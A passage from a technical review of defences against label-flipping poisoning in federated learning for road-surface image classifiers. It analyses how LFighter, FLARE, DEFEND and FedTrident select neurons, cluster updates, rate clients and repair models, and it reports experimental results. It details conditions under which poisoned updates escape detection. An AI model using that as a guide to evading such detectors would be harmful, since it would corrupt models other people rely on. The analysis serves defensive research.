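In the middle row, the attacked pair scores below the 32.4 for ice, although the clients disagree as strongly as before. Real updates have hundreds of parameters per neuron and rarely cancel exactly. But the undefended global model tends to settle where honest and malicious corrections balance, so near-cancellation at the attacked pair is a natural outcome of the attack.

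Honest clients with many ice images can also move the ice neuron's weights in a different direction from honest clients with none. Suppose six honest clients with a lot of ice change this neuron by 2.5, while the other eight honest clients change it by 0.8 and the malicious clients by 1, both in the opposite direction to the six. The sum is 27.4, slightly above the attacked pair's 26. But I is now 1.4, which raises the score to 65.8, far above the attacked pair's 41.6. The angular factor makes the error worse here because uneven data produces the same pattern as an attack.

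The difference between the overall results of DEFEND and FedTrident does not show how much the factor helps, because FedTrident also penalises suspicious clients differently and repairs the global model after excluding them.

### Which class is the source

The sums and scores identify two neurons but not which one corresponds to the source class. Clustering does not need this information because it uses the changes at both neurons. DEFEND and FedTrident need it for another step, in which the server tests the new global model and rejects it if source recall drops or the attack success rate rises too much.

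Both papers infer the source class from an assumed order of hazard, numbering the classes so that a larger number means a more dangerous road. Flipping water (3) to dry (1) goes from a larger number to a smaller one, so the source should be the class with the larger number. FedTrident and FLARE both describe the attacker this way, but FedTrident's inference rule treats the class with the smaller number as the source. The DEFEND paper does the same in both its description of the attacker and its inference rule, which contradicts its own numbering.

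If implemented as written, either rule would mistake a water-to-dry attack for a dry-to-water attack. In the confusion matrix used earlier to introduce the measures, a server checking the wrong direction would measure 94% of dry images classified correctly and only 1% classified as water. These figures would give little reason to reject the model, even though it misclassified half of the water images. The code for the experiments may have used the correct order, but the published formulas are not enough to confirm this.

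Even a consistent hazard order works only if attackers want drivers to underestimate danger. A detector using it would misinterpret an attack that changes labels from dry to water to slow traffic. The order is also hard to define for the 27-class task, because its classes combine several properties. For example, it is unclear whether wet mud is more dangerous than dry but severely uneven asphalt.

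Neither rule uses the signs of the bias changes in the updates. Flipped labels raise the bias of the target neuron and lower that of the source neuron. Once the server has separated the poisoned updates, it could determine the direction of the attack from their average bias changes. This would work for attacks in either direction, but only if the clustering was correct.

### Rounds without an attack, many classes and rare classes

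The rule selects two neurons whether or not there is an attack. In the FLARE simulations, the server draws eight clients from 40, of whom 12 are malicious, so about 4% of rounds, or two or three in a run of 60, contain no malicious client. In the DEFEND simulations, the chance of such a round is initially only about 3 in 10,000 because the cohorts are larger. It rises as the server excludes malicious clients, so if the defence works well, many rounds will have no attack.

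In those rounds, the selected neurons are the two that honest clients moved the most. Requiring a minimum lead over the other neurons would not reliably solve the problem, because uneven honest data can raise a neuron's sum more than an attack does. In the earlier example, the attack raised the sum from 20 to 26, and uneven honest data raised it from 20 to 27. Liu and Papadimitratos recognised that some rounds have no poisoned updates and chose a clustering method for FLARE that does not have to form two groups. DEFEND and FedTrident go back to forming exactly two clusters.

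The rule is more likely to choose a wrong neuron when there are more classes. Suppose that each unattacked neuron has a 2% chance of overtaking the attacked pair in a given round, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is about 8% with six classes, 40% with 27, and 86% with 100. Real neurons are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the trend. The trend matters because, according to Tolpegin and colleagues, an attack on one pair is harder to notice in a model with 100 or more classes, since it affects so few of them.

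The attack signal can also weaken when a malicious client has few source-class images to relabel. Each client in the 27-class task has about 540 training images on average, or 20 per class, compared with about 98 per class in the friction task. With a Dirichlet α of 1, nearly a quarter of clients would have less than 1% of their images, or about five images, in the source class.

A source class that is rare for other reasons has the same effect. If only two of the six malicious clients in the example hold water images, the sums for the attacked pair fall from 26 to 22. The DEFEND rule can then be misled if honest clients move an unattacked neuron by only 1.14 on average. Such an attack does less damage in that round, but source recall for a rare class may already be low because few honest clients can train the model to recognise it.

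### Inferring the target from features

In ordinary federated learning, the server has to rely on parameters because clients send nothing else. In split federated learning, each client runs only the first layers of the network and sends the resulting features, with their labels, to the server, which runs the remaining layers. *TOFD* (Xie, Huang and Lyu, 2026) uses these features to infer which classes are under attack.

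For each class, the server summarises a client's features by their means and variances. It then compares this summary with a running record of features it previously accepted as clean, using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures the effort needed to reshape one distribution into another. The server treats clients as suspects if their distance is far above the median.

Honest clients with unusual data can also become suspects, so TOFD applies a second test. It measures how much the combined distribution of the accepted clients would shift if the suspect's features were added. The suspect passes if this shift is no larger than the largest shift caused by removing any single accepted client. If the suspect fails, the server infers that it is attacking that class.

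A client that has relabelled water images as "dry" sends their features under the label "dry". This makes the target class, "dry", the unusual one, so the server can identify it without a hazard order. Because TOFD tests each class separately, it can also find several attacked classes or none, whereas the top-two rule always returns a pair. However, TOFD requires clients to send the server the label of every training image, which ordinary federated learning keeps on the vehicle.

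## How the detectors cluster updates into benign and poisoned

After selecting two output neurons, the server keeps only the changes at those two neurons from each update. For ResNet-18, this leaves 1,026 numbers per client, so a cohort of 20 clients becomes 20 points in a 1,026-dimensional space. The count is 2,562 for EfficientNet-B1, another convolutional network in the road experiments, and 386 for DeiT-Tiny.

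The server must divide these points into groups and then decide which group is poisoned. It has no known poisoned updates for comparison, so both steps depend on assumptions about how honest and malicious clients differ.

### k-means in LFighter

For IID or moderately uneven data, LFighter uses k-means with two clusters. The algorithm works as follows.

1. It places two centres among the points.
2. It assigns each point to the nearer centre.
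3. It moves each centre to the average of its points.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until no point changes cluster.

In the earlier example, each client has 300 images of dry, wet or water-covered roads. If we plot only the bias changes for "dry" and "water", a balanced honest client is at (0, 0), an honest client with only dry roads is at (+30, −15), and a malicious client with 100 relabelled water images is at (+100, −100). With ten balanced honest clients, four dry-only honest clients and six malicious clients, k-means puts all 14 honest clients in one cluster and the six malicious ones in the other.

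A malicious client with only 20 water images, and otherwise equal numbers of dry and wet ones, would be at (+26, −32). K-means would group it with the honest clients because it is much closer to their centre. Its update does less damage than one trained on 100 relabelled images, but it still enters the global model.

The boundary between the two clusters always lies halfway between their centres, even if one cluster is compact and the other is widely spread. This is a weakness on non-IID data, where honest updates spread widely and some fall on the poisoned side of the boundary.

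### HDBSCAN in LFighter and FLARE

HDBSCAN searches for dense regions and does not need the number of clusters in advance. It first measures how far each point is from its nearest neighbours, which shows how crowded its surroundings are. It then links nearby points, using a distance that accounts for this crowding. As it lowers the maximum distance for a link, large groups break into smaller ones. It keeps the groups that have at least a minimum number of members and persist over a wide range of distances, and it treats the remaining points as outliers.

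When each client holds a single class, LFighter clusters the updates using HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of two. For each cluster, the server averages the updates and finds the output neuron that changed most. If two clusters share the same neuron, the server flags the smaller cluster. Attackers share this neuron with the honest clients that hold the target class, so the rule requires that the attackers be fewer than those clients. The attackers can still outnumber the honest clients that hold the source class.

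LFighter also flags every outlier, so a single attacker cannot avoid detection just because its update belongs to no cluster. This rule also removes honest clients with unusual data, such as the only client in the cohort with images of ice.

FLARE applies HDBSCAN to every cohort and flags only the outliers. Flagging only outliers conflicts with the observation by Jebreel and colleagues that malicious updates resemble one another. If the minimum cluster size is two, two similar malicious updates can form a cluster and go unflagged. With FLARE's cohorts of eight, about 77% of rounds contain at least two attackers before any exclusions.

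A minimum size of five would fit the rule better. A cohort of eight could then contain only one cluster, and every update outside it would be an outlier. But updates from honest clients with unusual data would also be outliers, and in about 4% of rounds there would be five attackers, enough to form the cluster themselves. Liu and Papadimitratos do not give the minimum size they used for FLARE.

### The Gaussian mixture model in DEFEND and FedTrident

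DEFEND and FedTrident replace HDBSCAN with a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), which treats the updates as draws from two normal distributions. The probability density of an update x is

p(x) = λ₁N(x; μ₁, S₁) + λ₂N(x; μ₂, S₂).

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are the shares of updates from each distribution and add up to one. Each distribution has a centre μ and a covariance matrix S, which describes how widely the updates spread in every direction and which parameters vary together. With d numbers per client, the normal density is

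N(x; μ, S) = (2π)^(−d/2) |S|^(−1/2) exp(−½(x − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(x − μ)),

where |S| is the determinant of S. The probability that client k belongs to cluster j follows from comparing the two terms of the mixture:

rₖⱼ = λⱼN(xₖ; μⱼ, Sⱼ) / p(xₖ).

The server must estimate both these membership probabilities and the parameters of the distributions, and each estimate depends on the other. The standard method is an iterative algorithm called expectation-maximisation.

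1. Choose starting values, often from a k-means split.
2. Expectation: calculate every rₖⱼ from the current parameters.
3. Maximisation: recalculate the parameters, counting each client in proportion to its membership. With nⱼ = Σₖ rₖⱼ, the new values for a cohort of n clients are λⱼ = nⱼ/n, μⱼ = Σₖ rₖⱼxₖ/nⱼ and Sⱼ = Σₖ rₖⱼ(xₖ − μⱼ)(xₖ − μⱼ)ᵀ/nⱼ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the fit barely improves.

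The fit never gets worse from one pass to the next, but the loop can stop at a solution that isn't the best, so the starting values can affect the result.

### Does soft assignment help with uneven data?

Liu and Papadimitratos argue that a GMM suits non-IID data because it gives each client a probability and avoids the rigid boundaries of k-means and HDBSCAN. However, DEFEND and FedTrident both then put each client in one of two groups. They average the updates in one group and discard those in the other, so they treat a client with a 51% probability of being poisoned the same as one with 99%.

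A GMM can still outperform k-means because it allows the two clusters to have different spreads. Suppose a single number describes each update. Honest updates make up 70% of the total and have mean 0 and standard deviation 2, while poisoned updates have mean 4 and standard deviation 0.5. With many clients, k-means places the boundary at about 1.27. The table compares k-means with a GMM that has estimated the two distributions correctly.

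| Update | GMM probability of being poisoned | GMM decision | k-means decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% | Benign | Poisoned |
| 3 | 42% | Benign | Poisoned |
| 4 | 93% | Poisoned | Poisoned |
| 6 | 5% | Benign | Poisoned |

In this example, k-means flags about 26% of honest updates and the GMM flags about 6%, but the GMM misses about 3% of poisoned updates while k-means misses almost none. The GMM flags fewer honest updates because it allows the clusters to have different spreads. Its probabilities don't contribute to this improvement, since the final decisions use only which cluster is more likely.

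### Too many dimensions for 20 clients

This example gives the GMM the spread of each cluster, but a server has to estimate it. For ResNet-18, a full covariance matrix has 1,026 × 1,027 / 2 = 526,851 free values per cluster. The whole cohort provides only 20 × 1,026 = 20,520 numbers from which to estimate two such matrices and the two centres.

Six updates can vary around their average in at most five directions. The estimated variance in the other 1,021 directions is zero, so the determinant is zero and the density formula divides by zero. Software usually avoids this by adding a small constant to every variance. An update outside the cluster almost always differs from it in some of those 1,021 directions. The formula divides the square of that difference by the small constant, which makes the update's probability of belonging to the cluster practically zero. If the loop started from a k-means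 split, no client would change cluster and the GMM would return that split.

Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, uses a full covariance matrix, a k-means start and a constant of one millionth by default. The size of the updates determines whether this constant is small enough to keep the initial k-means split from changing.

Restricting the covariance matrix reduces the number of values to estimate. A spherical covariance assumes the same variance in every direction and needs one value per cluster. A diagonal covariance allows a different variance for each parameter but no correlations, and needs 1,026 values per cluster. The server could also compress the updates to two dimensions first, so that a full covariance matrix has three free values.

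The DEFEND and FedTrident papers do not state which covariance they use, and they mention dimension reduction only for plotting. Liu and Papadimitratos estimate that the computation needed for clustering grows in proportion to the number of parameters per neuron, which suggests a spherical or diagonal covariance. With a full covariance, it would grow with the cube of that number.

A simpler covariance makes the GMM workable, but the membership probabilities still become extreme in high dimensions. If both clusters have equal weight and the same spherical variance σ², the log-odds that an update belongs to cluster 1 are (D₂² − D₁²) / (2σ²), where D₁ and D₂ are its distances to the two centres. The squared distance from an update to its own centre is typically about dσ², because each of the d dimensions contributes σ² on average. If the squared distance to the other centre is only 1% larger,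 the log-odds are 0.005d in favour of the update's own cluster.

| Numbers per client | Case | Probability of belonging to the slightly nearer cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Compressed to two dimensions | 50.2% |
| 386 | DeiT-Tiny | 87.3% |
| 1,026 | ResNet-18 | 99.4% |
| 2,562 | EfficientNet-B1 | 99.9997% |

With ResNet-18, the GMM assigns an update almost exactly between the two centres to one cluster with near certainty, even though its membership should be uncertain. The formula treats the 1,026 parameters as independent evidence, although they all come from the same few hundred images and many of them move together. The probabilities are therefore close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. Using them as weights in the average would change little unless the server first reduced the number of dimensions.

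No published experiment on these detectors isolates the effect of the GMM. DEFEND outperforms FLARE, but the two also differ in how they label clusters and exclude clients. The FedTrident experiments vary how uneven the data is, but only from a Dirichlet α of 1 towards IID, so they leave out the more uneven data where soft assignment is supposed to help.

FedTrident's results with detection alone, without client exclusion or model repair, measure the clustering indirectly. On the friction task with ResNet-18, source recall was 61.04%, compared with 72.28% for training with no attack and no defense. The clustering evidently made errors that lowered recall, though some of them may have come from choosing the wrong neurons.

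### Deciding which cluster is poisoned

Neither k-means nor a GMM indicates which of its clusters is poisoned. LFighter gives each cluster a score that combines the similarity of its updates, because attackers share a goal, with its size, because attackers are usually the minority.

1. For each update, the server finds the largest angle between it and any other update in its cluster.
2. It averages these angles over the cluster. A low average means the updates point in similar directions.
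3. It multiplies the average by the cluster's share of the cohort.
4. It flags the cluster with the lower score.

If 14 honest updates have an average largest angle of 80 degrees and six poisoned ones have an average of 40, the scores are 0.7 × 80 = 56 and 0.3 × 40 = 12. The server correctly flags the poisoned cluster, and with these angles it would keep doing so until attackers made up two thirds of the cohort.

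The score fails when a cluster contains only one update. The published procedure then compares that update only with itself, so the largest angle, and therefore the score, is zero, and the server always flags the cluster. If k-means separates one honest client with very unusual data from everyone else, LFighter discards that client's update and keeps all the poisoned ones.

DEFEND and FedTrident flag the denser cluster, regardless of its size. Their papers do not define density, although the choice of measure can reverse the result. For example, two honest updates of length 23 might be 80 degrees apart and two poisoned updates of length 64 might be 40 degrees apart, with the lengths taken from the CIFAR-10 measurement. The poisoned pair is denser by angle, but the honest pair is denser by Euclidean distance, because its members are about 30 units apart and the poisoned ones about 44.

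Even when the detector compares updates by angle, the assumption that poisoned updates form the denser cluster may fail once the global model has been poisoned. The large corrections then come from honest clients with water images, and they all point in the same direction. The malicious clients' corrections are small, so differences between their datasets account for a larger share of each correction. The honest cluster could then be the denser one, and the server would discard the updates that would have repaired the model.

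Flagging the smaller cluster avoids measuring density, but it requires an honest majority in every cohort. The next table shows how often a cohort of 20 drawn from 100 clients has a malicious majority, before any exclusions.

| Malicious clients in 100 | Average in the cohort | Standard deviation | Rounds with a malicious majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 1.8 | 0.8% |
| 40 | 8 | 2.0 | 10% |
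| 50 | 10 | 2.0 | 40% |

If the clusters were correct, the smaller-cluster rule would pick the wrong cluster less than once per 60-round run on average with 30 malicious clients. In another 2% of rounds, the two clusters would be the same size. With 50 malicious clients, the rule would be wrong in two out of five rounds and tied in one out of five. DEFEND's threat model allows for such cases, and the density rule is more useful in them. At the default rate of 30%, however, cluster size is a fairly reliable criterion that DEFEND does not use.

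Tabassum and Wu (2026) also rejected the smaller-cluster rule for the main clustering step of *STAR-FL*. Their detector compresses the whole last layer of each update to two dimensions with principal component analysis, then applies k-means. It flags the cluster whose updates have the higher average cosine similarity to one another. The compression removes most of the dimension problem described above. But the tests covered backdoor attacks, whose poisoned updates may cluster differently from those of a label-flipping attack.

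STAR-FL's rule also depends on cluster size, although its formula contains no size term. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average of all updates first, which puts that average at the origin. With 14 honest and six poisoned updates, the smaller cluster's centre must then be 14/6, or about 2.3, times as far from the origin as the larger one's. Suppose the centres are 3 and 7 units from the origin and both clusters extend 2 units to either side. The angle at the origin between updates at opposite edges is about 67 degrees for the larger cluster but only 32 degrees for the smaller one. The smaller cluster therefore has the higher cosine similarity, even though both are equally wide. If attackers were the majority, the honest cluster would be the smaller one, and this effect would favour flagging it.

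### When two clusters are the wrong number

K-means with two centres and a GMM with two components normally split the cohort in two even if every client is honest. FLARE used HDBSCAN to try to avoid this, but the DEFEND and FedTrident papers do not discuss the problem. Both detectors have a validation step that can reject a new global model, but this does not solve the problem because it does not restore the discarded updates.

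In a round without an attack, the server discards at least one honest update and may discard many more. If the updates form one evenly spread group, k-means splits it near the middle and the server discards about half of them. Averaging 10 updates instead of 20 increases the random error of the average by about 41%.

The loss is more serious when honest clients fall into natural groups. Suppose all 20 cars in a cohort are honest. Five are from a mountain region and have 300 ice images each, while the other 15 have 50 each. The mountain cars have similar data, so they are likely to form the denser cluster. Discarding them removes a quarter of the clients but two thirds of the ice images (1,500 of 2,250). If the same cars keep appearing in the denser cluster, the repeated false positives also lower their ratings and can lead to their exclusion.

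Natural groups among clients can also hide an attack. K-means searches for the split with the largest value of (n₁n₂/n)D², where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two clusters, n is their total and D is the distance between their centres. For a given D, this value is larger for more even splits. With 20 clients, separating six attackers from 14 honest clients gives 4.2D², while a ten-ten split gives 5D². An even split along a natural division therefore has the larger value if its centres are at least 92% as far apart as those of the honest and malicious clients. With only two attackers, the threshold is 60%. The attackers then end up in a cluster with honest clients, and the server either keeps the poisoned updates or discards many honest ones along with them. The same problem arises when attackers form several groups of their own.

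STAR-FL adds a second check based on each client's history. It predicts a client's update from a moving average of its earlier ones, measures how similar the actual update is to the prediction, and flags the smaller group of clients with unusually low similarity. This check could protect honest clients from a forced split, but the paper is inconsistent about how the two checks are combined. According to the text, the server removes an update only if both checks flag it, but the published algorithm keeps only clients that pass both checks, so one flag is enough for removal.

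The difference matters because the attackers in the STAR-FL experiments add triggers only in every third round. If one flag is enough, the server also discards a whole cluster in the other two rounds, when no data is poisoned. If both are necessary, an honest client with a history of consistent updates can avoid being discarded. But so can an attacker that flips labels in every round, since its updates are consistent too.

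A server could instead test whether two clusters describe the cohort better than one. With a common test, the Bayesian information criterion, the server accepts the second cluster only if it improves the fit by more than a penalty for the extra parameters. For 20 clients with 1,026 numbers each and spherical clusters of equal spread, a rough calculation shows that the second cluster must reduce the total squared distance to the centres by about 14%.

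Updates from honest clients can easily meet this requirement when their data is uneven. Splitting a single normal distribution at its mean removes about 64% of the variance in the direction of the split. If one difference between honest clients, such as how many water images they hold, accounts for more than about 22% of the total variance, the test would accept two clusters even without an attack.

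## Client exclusion and model repair after detection

Clustering sorts each round's updates separately, so DEFEND and FedTrident also keep a rating for each client and test each new global model before accepting it. FedTrident adds a repair step that subtracts an excluded client's past updates. Most published results measure these steps together with clustering.

### Client ratings

In FLARE, the server counts how many times it flags each client and excludes a client once its count passes a threshold. Accepted updates never lower the count, so an honest client with any nonzero false-positive rate reaches the threshold if training lasts long enough. If the server wrongly flags a client 10% of the times it is selected, the client collects four flags in 40 selections on average.

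In DEFEND, Liu and Papadimitratos give each client a rating between 0 and 1, starting at 0.80. The rating rises by 0.05 when the server accepts the client's update and falls by 0.20 when the server flags it, so accepted updates can offset earlier flags. The server permanently excludes a client whose rating reaches zero. This takes four consecutive flags for a new client and five for a client at the maximum rating of 1.

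If the server flags a client in a share p of its selections, the average change in its rating per selection is

0.05(1 − p) − 0.20p = 0.05 − 0.25p.

A client's expected rating change is zero when the server flags it 20% of the time (p = 20%). An honest client that the server flags more often drifts towards exclusion, and a malicious client that it flags less often drifts towards the maximum rating. The ratings therefore separate the two groups only if the false positive rate is below 20% and the detection rate is above 20%.

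Liu and Papadimitratos changed the penalty for FedTrident to 0.15 times the number of consecutive flags. The penalty is 0.15 for a first flag, 0.30 for a second in a row and 0.45 for a third. These total 0.90, so three consecutive flags exclude a new client. If flags are independent, the average penalty per selection is 0.15p/(1 − p), and the drift turns negative at about 21%, almost the same point as in DEFEND.

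Drift takes time to have an effect, and training runs are short. If the server selects 20 of 100 clients in each of 60 rounds, each client takes part about 12 times. This number rises as the server excludes other clients, reaching about 17 if only 70 remain from the start. The table shows the calculated chance of exclusion within 12 selections, again assuming independent flags.

| Share of selections with a flag | DEFEND | FedTrident |
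|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% | 14% | 21% |
| 50% | 65% | 69% |
| 80% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

At a false positive rate of 20%, DEFEND would exclude about two of the 70 honest clients and FedTrident about four. At a detection rate of 80%, both would exclude nearly all malicious clients. In DEFEND, a malicious client would be selected five or six times on average before exclusion, and about one of its poisoned updates would go undetected, compared with 2.4 in 12 selections without exclusion.

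The two rules differ more when a client is flagged at every second selection. DEFEND excludes such a client at its ninth selection. FedTrident takes 15 selections, more than most clients get, because its penalty never exceeds 0.15 without consecutive flags.

Liu and Papadimitratos argue that ratings protect honest clients from occasional errors, such as those caused by small datasets or random variation in training. That holds for independent errors, but a car that photographs mostly ice has unusual data in every round, so the server may flag it repeatedly. Suppose the server flags the quarter of honest clients with the most unusual data 60% of the time and never flags the rest. The average false positive rate is only 15%, but DEFEND has an 86% chance of excluding each client in that quarter within 12 selections. Most of these clients would then stop contributing to the model.

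The risk also persists after the server has excluded every attacker, because the method still has to split the updates into two clusters, and every client it flags is then honest. If the server discards more than four updates in a cohort of 20, the average honest client's rating falls.

Neither published algorithm lets an excluded client return. In the FLARE paper, Liu and Papadimitratos also propose that the server report excluded clients to the authority that issues vehicle credentials, which could then revoke some or all of a car's credentials. The evidence against the car may only reflect unusual driving conditions.

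### Validating the new global model

After averaging the accepted updates, the server measures source recall and attack success rate for the inferred pair of classes and compares them with the previous round's values. If source recall has dropped or the attack success rate has risen by more than 10 percentage points, it discards the new model and keeps the old one.

The validation step could rescue a round in which the server kept the wrong cluster. Liu and Papadimitratos credit it, together with the neuron-wise analysis, for DEFEND's results when half the clients are malicious, but they did not run DEFEND without it. The FedTrident paper calls the step optional and says the defence remains effective without it. However, its experimental settings include validation thresholds, and its test of individual components does not isolate the effect of validation.

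Validation requires labelled images on the server. The road experiments divide the training images among the clients and reserve the test images for evaluating the model. Neither paper specifies which images the server uses for validation. If it used the test images, the reported scores would come from images already used to choose the model. Liu and Papadimitratos themselves criticise LFGurad, a rival detector for vehicles, for depending on a representative, trusted dataset.

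The dataset also has to be large enough. With 100 source-class images, a source recall of 75% has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance can account for a good part of a 10-point drop. Images of road conditions that few cars encounter are the hardest to collect.

The check also depends on the inferred pair. If the server selects the wrong neurons, or confuses source and target as the published formulas do, it monitors the wrong errors. Even a correct change of pair can mislead the server, because the algorithms store the last values without the classes they belong to. If an unchanged model recognises 95% of ice images and 75% of water images, and the inferred source class changes from ice to water, source recall appears to drop by 20 points and the server rejects the model. A change from water to ice could hide a real drop of the same size.

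A server with labelled images could avoid this by measuring every class. One confusion matrix for the friction task covers all six source classes and all 30 possible flips, so the server would not have to infer the source and target classes for validation.

The published procedure has three further weaknesses:

- It compares each model only with the one before. Source recall could fall by nine points in each of five rounds, 45 points in total, without triggering a rejection.
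- It stores the new values even after rejecting a model. If a model with 75% source recall is in use and the server rejects a candidate with 40%, the next candidate has to be compared with 40%. A model with 45% would pass.
- As printed, the condition rejects a model when the change in source recall is below the threshold, which both papers set to +0.1. Taken literally, the server would reject any model that had not improved by at least 10 points. The text describes a limit on decreases, so the threshold was probably meant to be −0.1.

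A rejection also has no effect on the ratings. If the server has kept the poisoned cluster and discarded the honest one, validation may catch the damage to the model, but the server still lowers the honest clients' ratings and raises the attackers', even though the rejection suggests that the clustering was wrong.

### Subtracting past updates

Excluding a client stops its future updates, but earlier ones that the server accepted are already part of the global model. FedTrident tries to remove them. For each client, the server keeps a running sum of accepted updates. When it excludes client a, it changes the global model from w to

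w′ = w − (1/Mₐ) Σₜ Δₐ,ₜ.

Here Δₐ,ₜ is the client's update in round t, and the sum covers the rounds in which the server accepted it. Mₐ is the average number of updates the server accepted per round over those rounds. If the server accepted two updates from the client that each raised a parameter by 0.40, and Mₐ was 14, the client raised the global parameter by 0.80/14, or about 0.057, and the repair lowers it by the same amount.

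An attacker that the server flags in its first three selections has no accepted updates, so the server has nothing to subtract. The repair matters for attackers that went undetected at first.

Keeping one sum of updates per client saves storage. A ResNet-18 update takes up about 43 megabytes, so 100 sums need roughly 4.3 gigabytes, compared with 51 gigabytes for all 1,200 updates in a run. But the server then has to use an average cohort size, because the sums don't preserve the weight of each update.

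One of the formula's two larger approximations is that it leaves the other clients' weights unchanged. If the client had never taken part, the server would have divided by one fewer client, so every other update would have had slightly more weight. With 14 accepted updates, the increase is a factor of 14/13, or about 8%. FedTrident ignores this difference on the grounds that cohorts are large.

It also ignores how the client's updates influenced other clients' updates. After a poisoned update enters the global model, honest clients start from the poisoned model and partly correct it. Suppose the poison moves a parameter 1 unit from its correct value and honest training removes 20% of the remaining error in each round. After five rounds, the error is 0.33. Subtracting the original update then changes the error to −0.67, which puts the parameter on the opposite side of the correct value and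 about twice as far from it as before the repair. Liu and Papadimitratos expect this error to be small if the client is excluded early.

For an attack that flips water to dry, such an overshoot would make the model more likely to classify images as water. That would raise source recall and lower attack success rate, even beyond their values without an attack. The friction results for ResNet-18 fit this explanation. Adding the repair raised source recall from 75.02% to 88.04%, compared with 72.28% for training without an attack. Global accuracy changed little, from 84.69% to 85.16%. The overshoot is only one possible cause, and the published measurements cannot confirm it, but removing poison alone would not be expected to raise source recall 16 points above that of a model that was never poisoned.

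The printed algorithm also differs from the formula by dividing by M, the number of clients selected, instead of the number accepted. With 20 selected and 14 accepted, it removes only 70% of the client's contribution. It adds updates to the running sums before validation, so after a rejected round the sums contain updates that never entered the global model, and a later repair would subtract them.

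### Why subtraction can damage the model

FedTrident's repair closely follows the method in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* by Wu, Zhu and colleagues. They tested it with ten clients that all held IID data and took part in every round. One client was an attacker from the start, and the server subtracted its updates after training.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy before | After subtraction | After distillation |
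|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 78.3% | 26.6% | 79.1% |
| GTSRB traffic signs, AlexNet | 99.7% | 11.2% | 99.2% |
| IMDB film reviews, DistilBERT | 92.4% | 91.6% | 92.9% |

Subtracting a malicious client's updates removed the backdoor but made both image models nearly useless, because those updates also contain much of what every client learns. DistilBERT, a language model that had learned most of what it needed before federated training, lost little accuracy. To restore accuracy, Wu and colleagues used knowledge distillation, in which the damaged model learns to reproduce the original model's predictions on a separate set of images or texts. *FedQUIT* (2024) describes subtraction followed by distillation as the pattern in earlier work.

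FedTrident omits distillation, which makes sense for label flipping. Distillation can safely copy a backdoored model's predictions on clean images, but a model poisoned by label flipping misclassifies ordinary water images, and distillation would pass that error on to the repaired model.

A single subtraction should also do less damage in FedTrident. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, the attacker contributed a tenth of every round. In FedTrident, a client with two accepted updates, each one of 14 in its round, contributed the equivalent of a seventh of one round. Even 30 such clients together contributed the equivalent of only about 4.3 of 60 rounds. Training usually continues after each repair, but not when the server excludes a client in the last round. FedTrident also repairs the model after validation, so the server does not test the repaired model before sending it out. The survey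 *Federated Unlearning* (2024) describes a more cautious method in which the server checks accuracy as it subtracts.

The repair is most harmful when the excluded client was honest. Suppose the server accepts a mountain car's first four updates, which brings its rating to 1, and then flags the next four. The penalties of 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 exclude the car, and the server subtracts its four accepted updates, removing part of what the model has learned about ice. An attacker flagged from the start would have no accepted updates to subtract, so the formula can remove more of an honest client's contribution than of a malicious one's.

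Later training is also less likely to correct this mistake. Honest clients with water images continue to train the model correctly after the server removes an attacker's updates, but if it removes the mountain car's updates, the model has to relearn ice without one of the few clients that had many images of it.

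## Experiments by the detectors' designers

The designers tested LFighter, FLARE, DEFEND and FedTrident in simulations, mostly by evaluating the finished model. In the main experiments, every malicious client flipped the same pair of labels from the first round to the last.

### From digits to road images

LFighter appeared in 2022, with a journal version in 2024. Jebreel and colleagues tested it on three datasets, with attackers making up as many as half of the clients. The attackers relabelled sevens as ones on MNIST and dogs as cats on CIFAR-10. The researchers report that LFighter achieved higher overall accuracy and source recall than several earlier defences, with a lower attack success rate and less variation in source recall during training. The later papers on road images do not measure this variation.

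Liu and Papadimitratos used the Road Surface Classification Dataset for FLARE, DEFEND and FedTrident. The dataset contains one million images from vehicle cameras, from which they drew a smaller set for each of three tasks. They chose one attack per task.

| Task | Classes | Training images | Test images | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 6 | 58,800 | 14,550 | Water to dry |
| Material | 4 | 57,000 | 15,000 | Gravel to asphalt |
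| Unevenness | 3 | 57,542 | 18,000 | Severely uneven to smooth |

They divided the training images among simulated clients using a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1 and trained for 60 rounds. In all three experiments, 30% of the clients were malicious.

### FLARE

With 40 clients and eight per round, Liu and Papadimitratos ran each FLARE experiment four times and published the averages. They trained three models (ResNet-18, EfficientNet-B1 and DeiT-Tiny) on each of the three tasks. These are the averages over the nine combinations, calculated from the published results:

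| Training | Source recall | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.1% | 6.6% |
| Attack, no defence | 53.8% | 45.7% |
| Attack, FLARE | 60.2% | 30.8% |

FLARE recovered a little over a quarter of the source recall lost to the attack. It worked best for EfficientNet-B1 on friction, where recall was 74.28%, compared with 60.13% without a defence and 80.18% without an attack. For ResNet-18 on unevenness, it barely changed recall (47.76%, compared with 46.74% without a defence). Liu and Papadimitratos called the remaining gap to attack-free training "huge".

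Even these averages are only a rough guide, because source recall and attack success rate again add up to more than 100% in four of the nine undefended results and two of the nine FLARE results. This may be because the two values come from different rounds of training.

### DEFEND

For DEFEND, Liu and Papadimitratos moved to 100 clients and 20 per round but kept the models, tasks and attacks from the FLARE experiment. These are the results for ResNet-18 on the friction task:

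| Training | Source recall | Attack success rate | Global accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.28% | 5.84% | 85.26% |
| Attack, no defence | 44.88% | 30.85% | 72.83% |
| Attack, FLARE | 61.72% | 14.64% | 82.80% |
| Attack, DEFEND | 74.20% | 2.84% | 84.93% |

The averages over all nine combinations of model and task show a similar pattern:

| Training | Source recall | Attack success rate | Global accuracy |
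|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 77.2% | 5.5% | 80.2% |
| Attack, no defence | 39.6% | 37.5% | 71.6% |
| Attack, FLARE | 59.2% | 18.9% | 75.9% |
| Attack, DEFEND | 79.8% | 5.2% | 76.9% |

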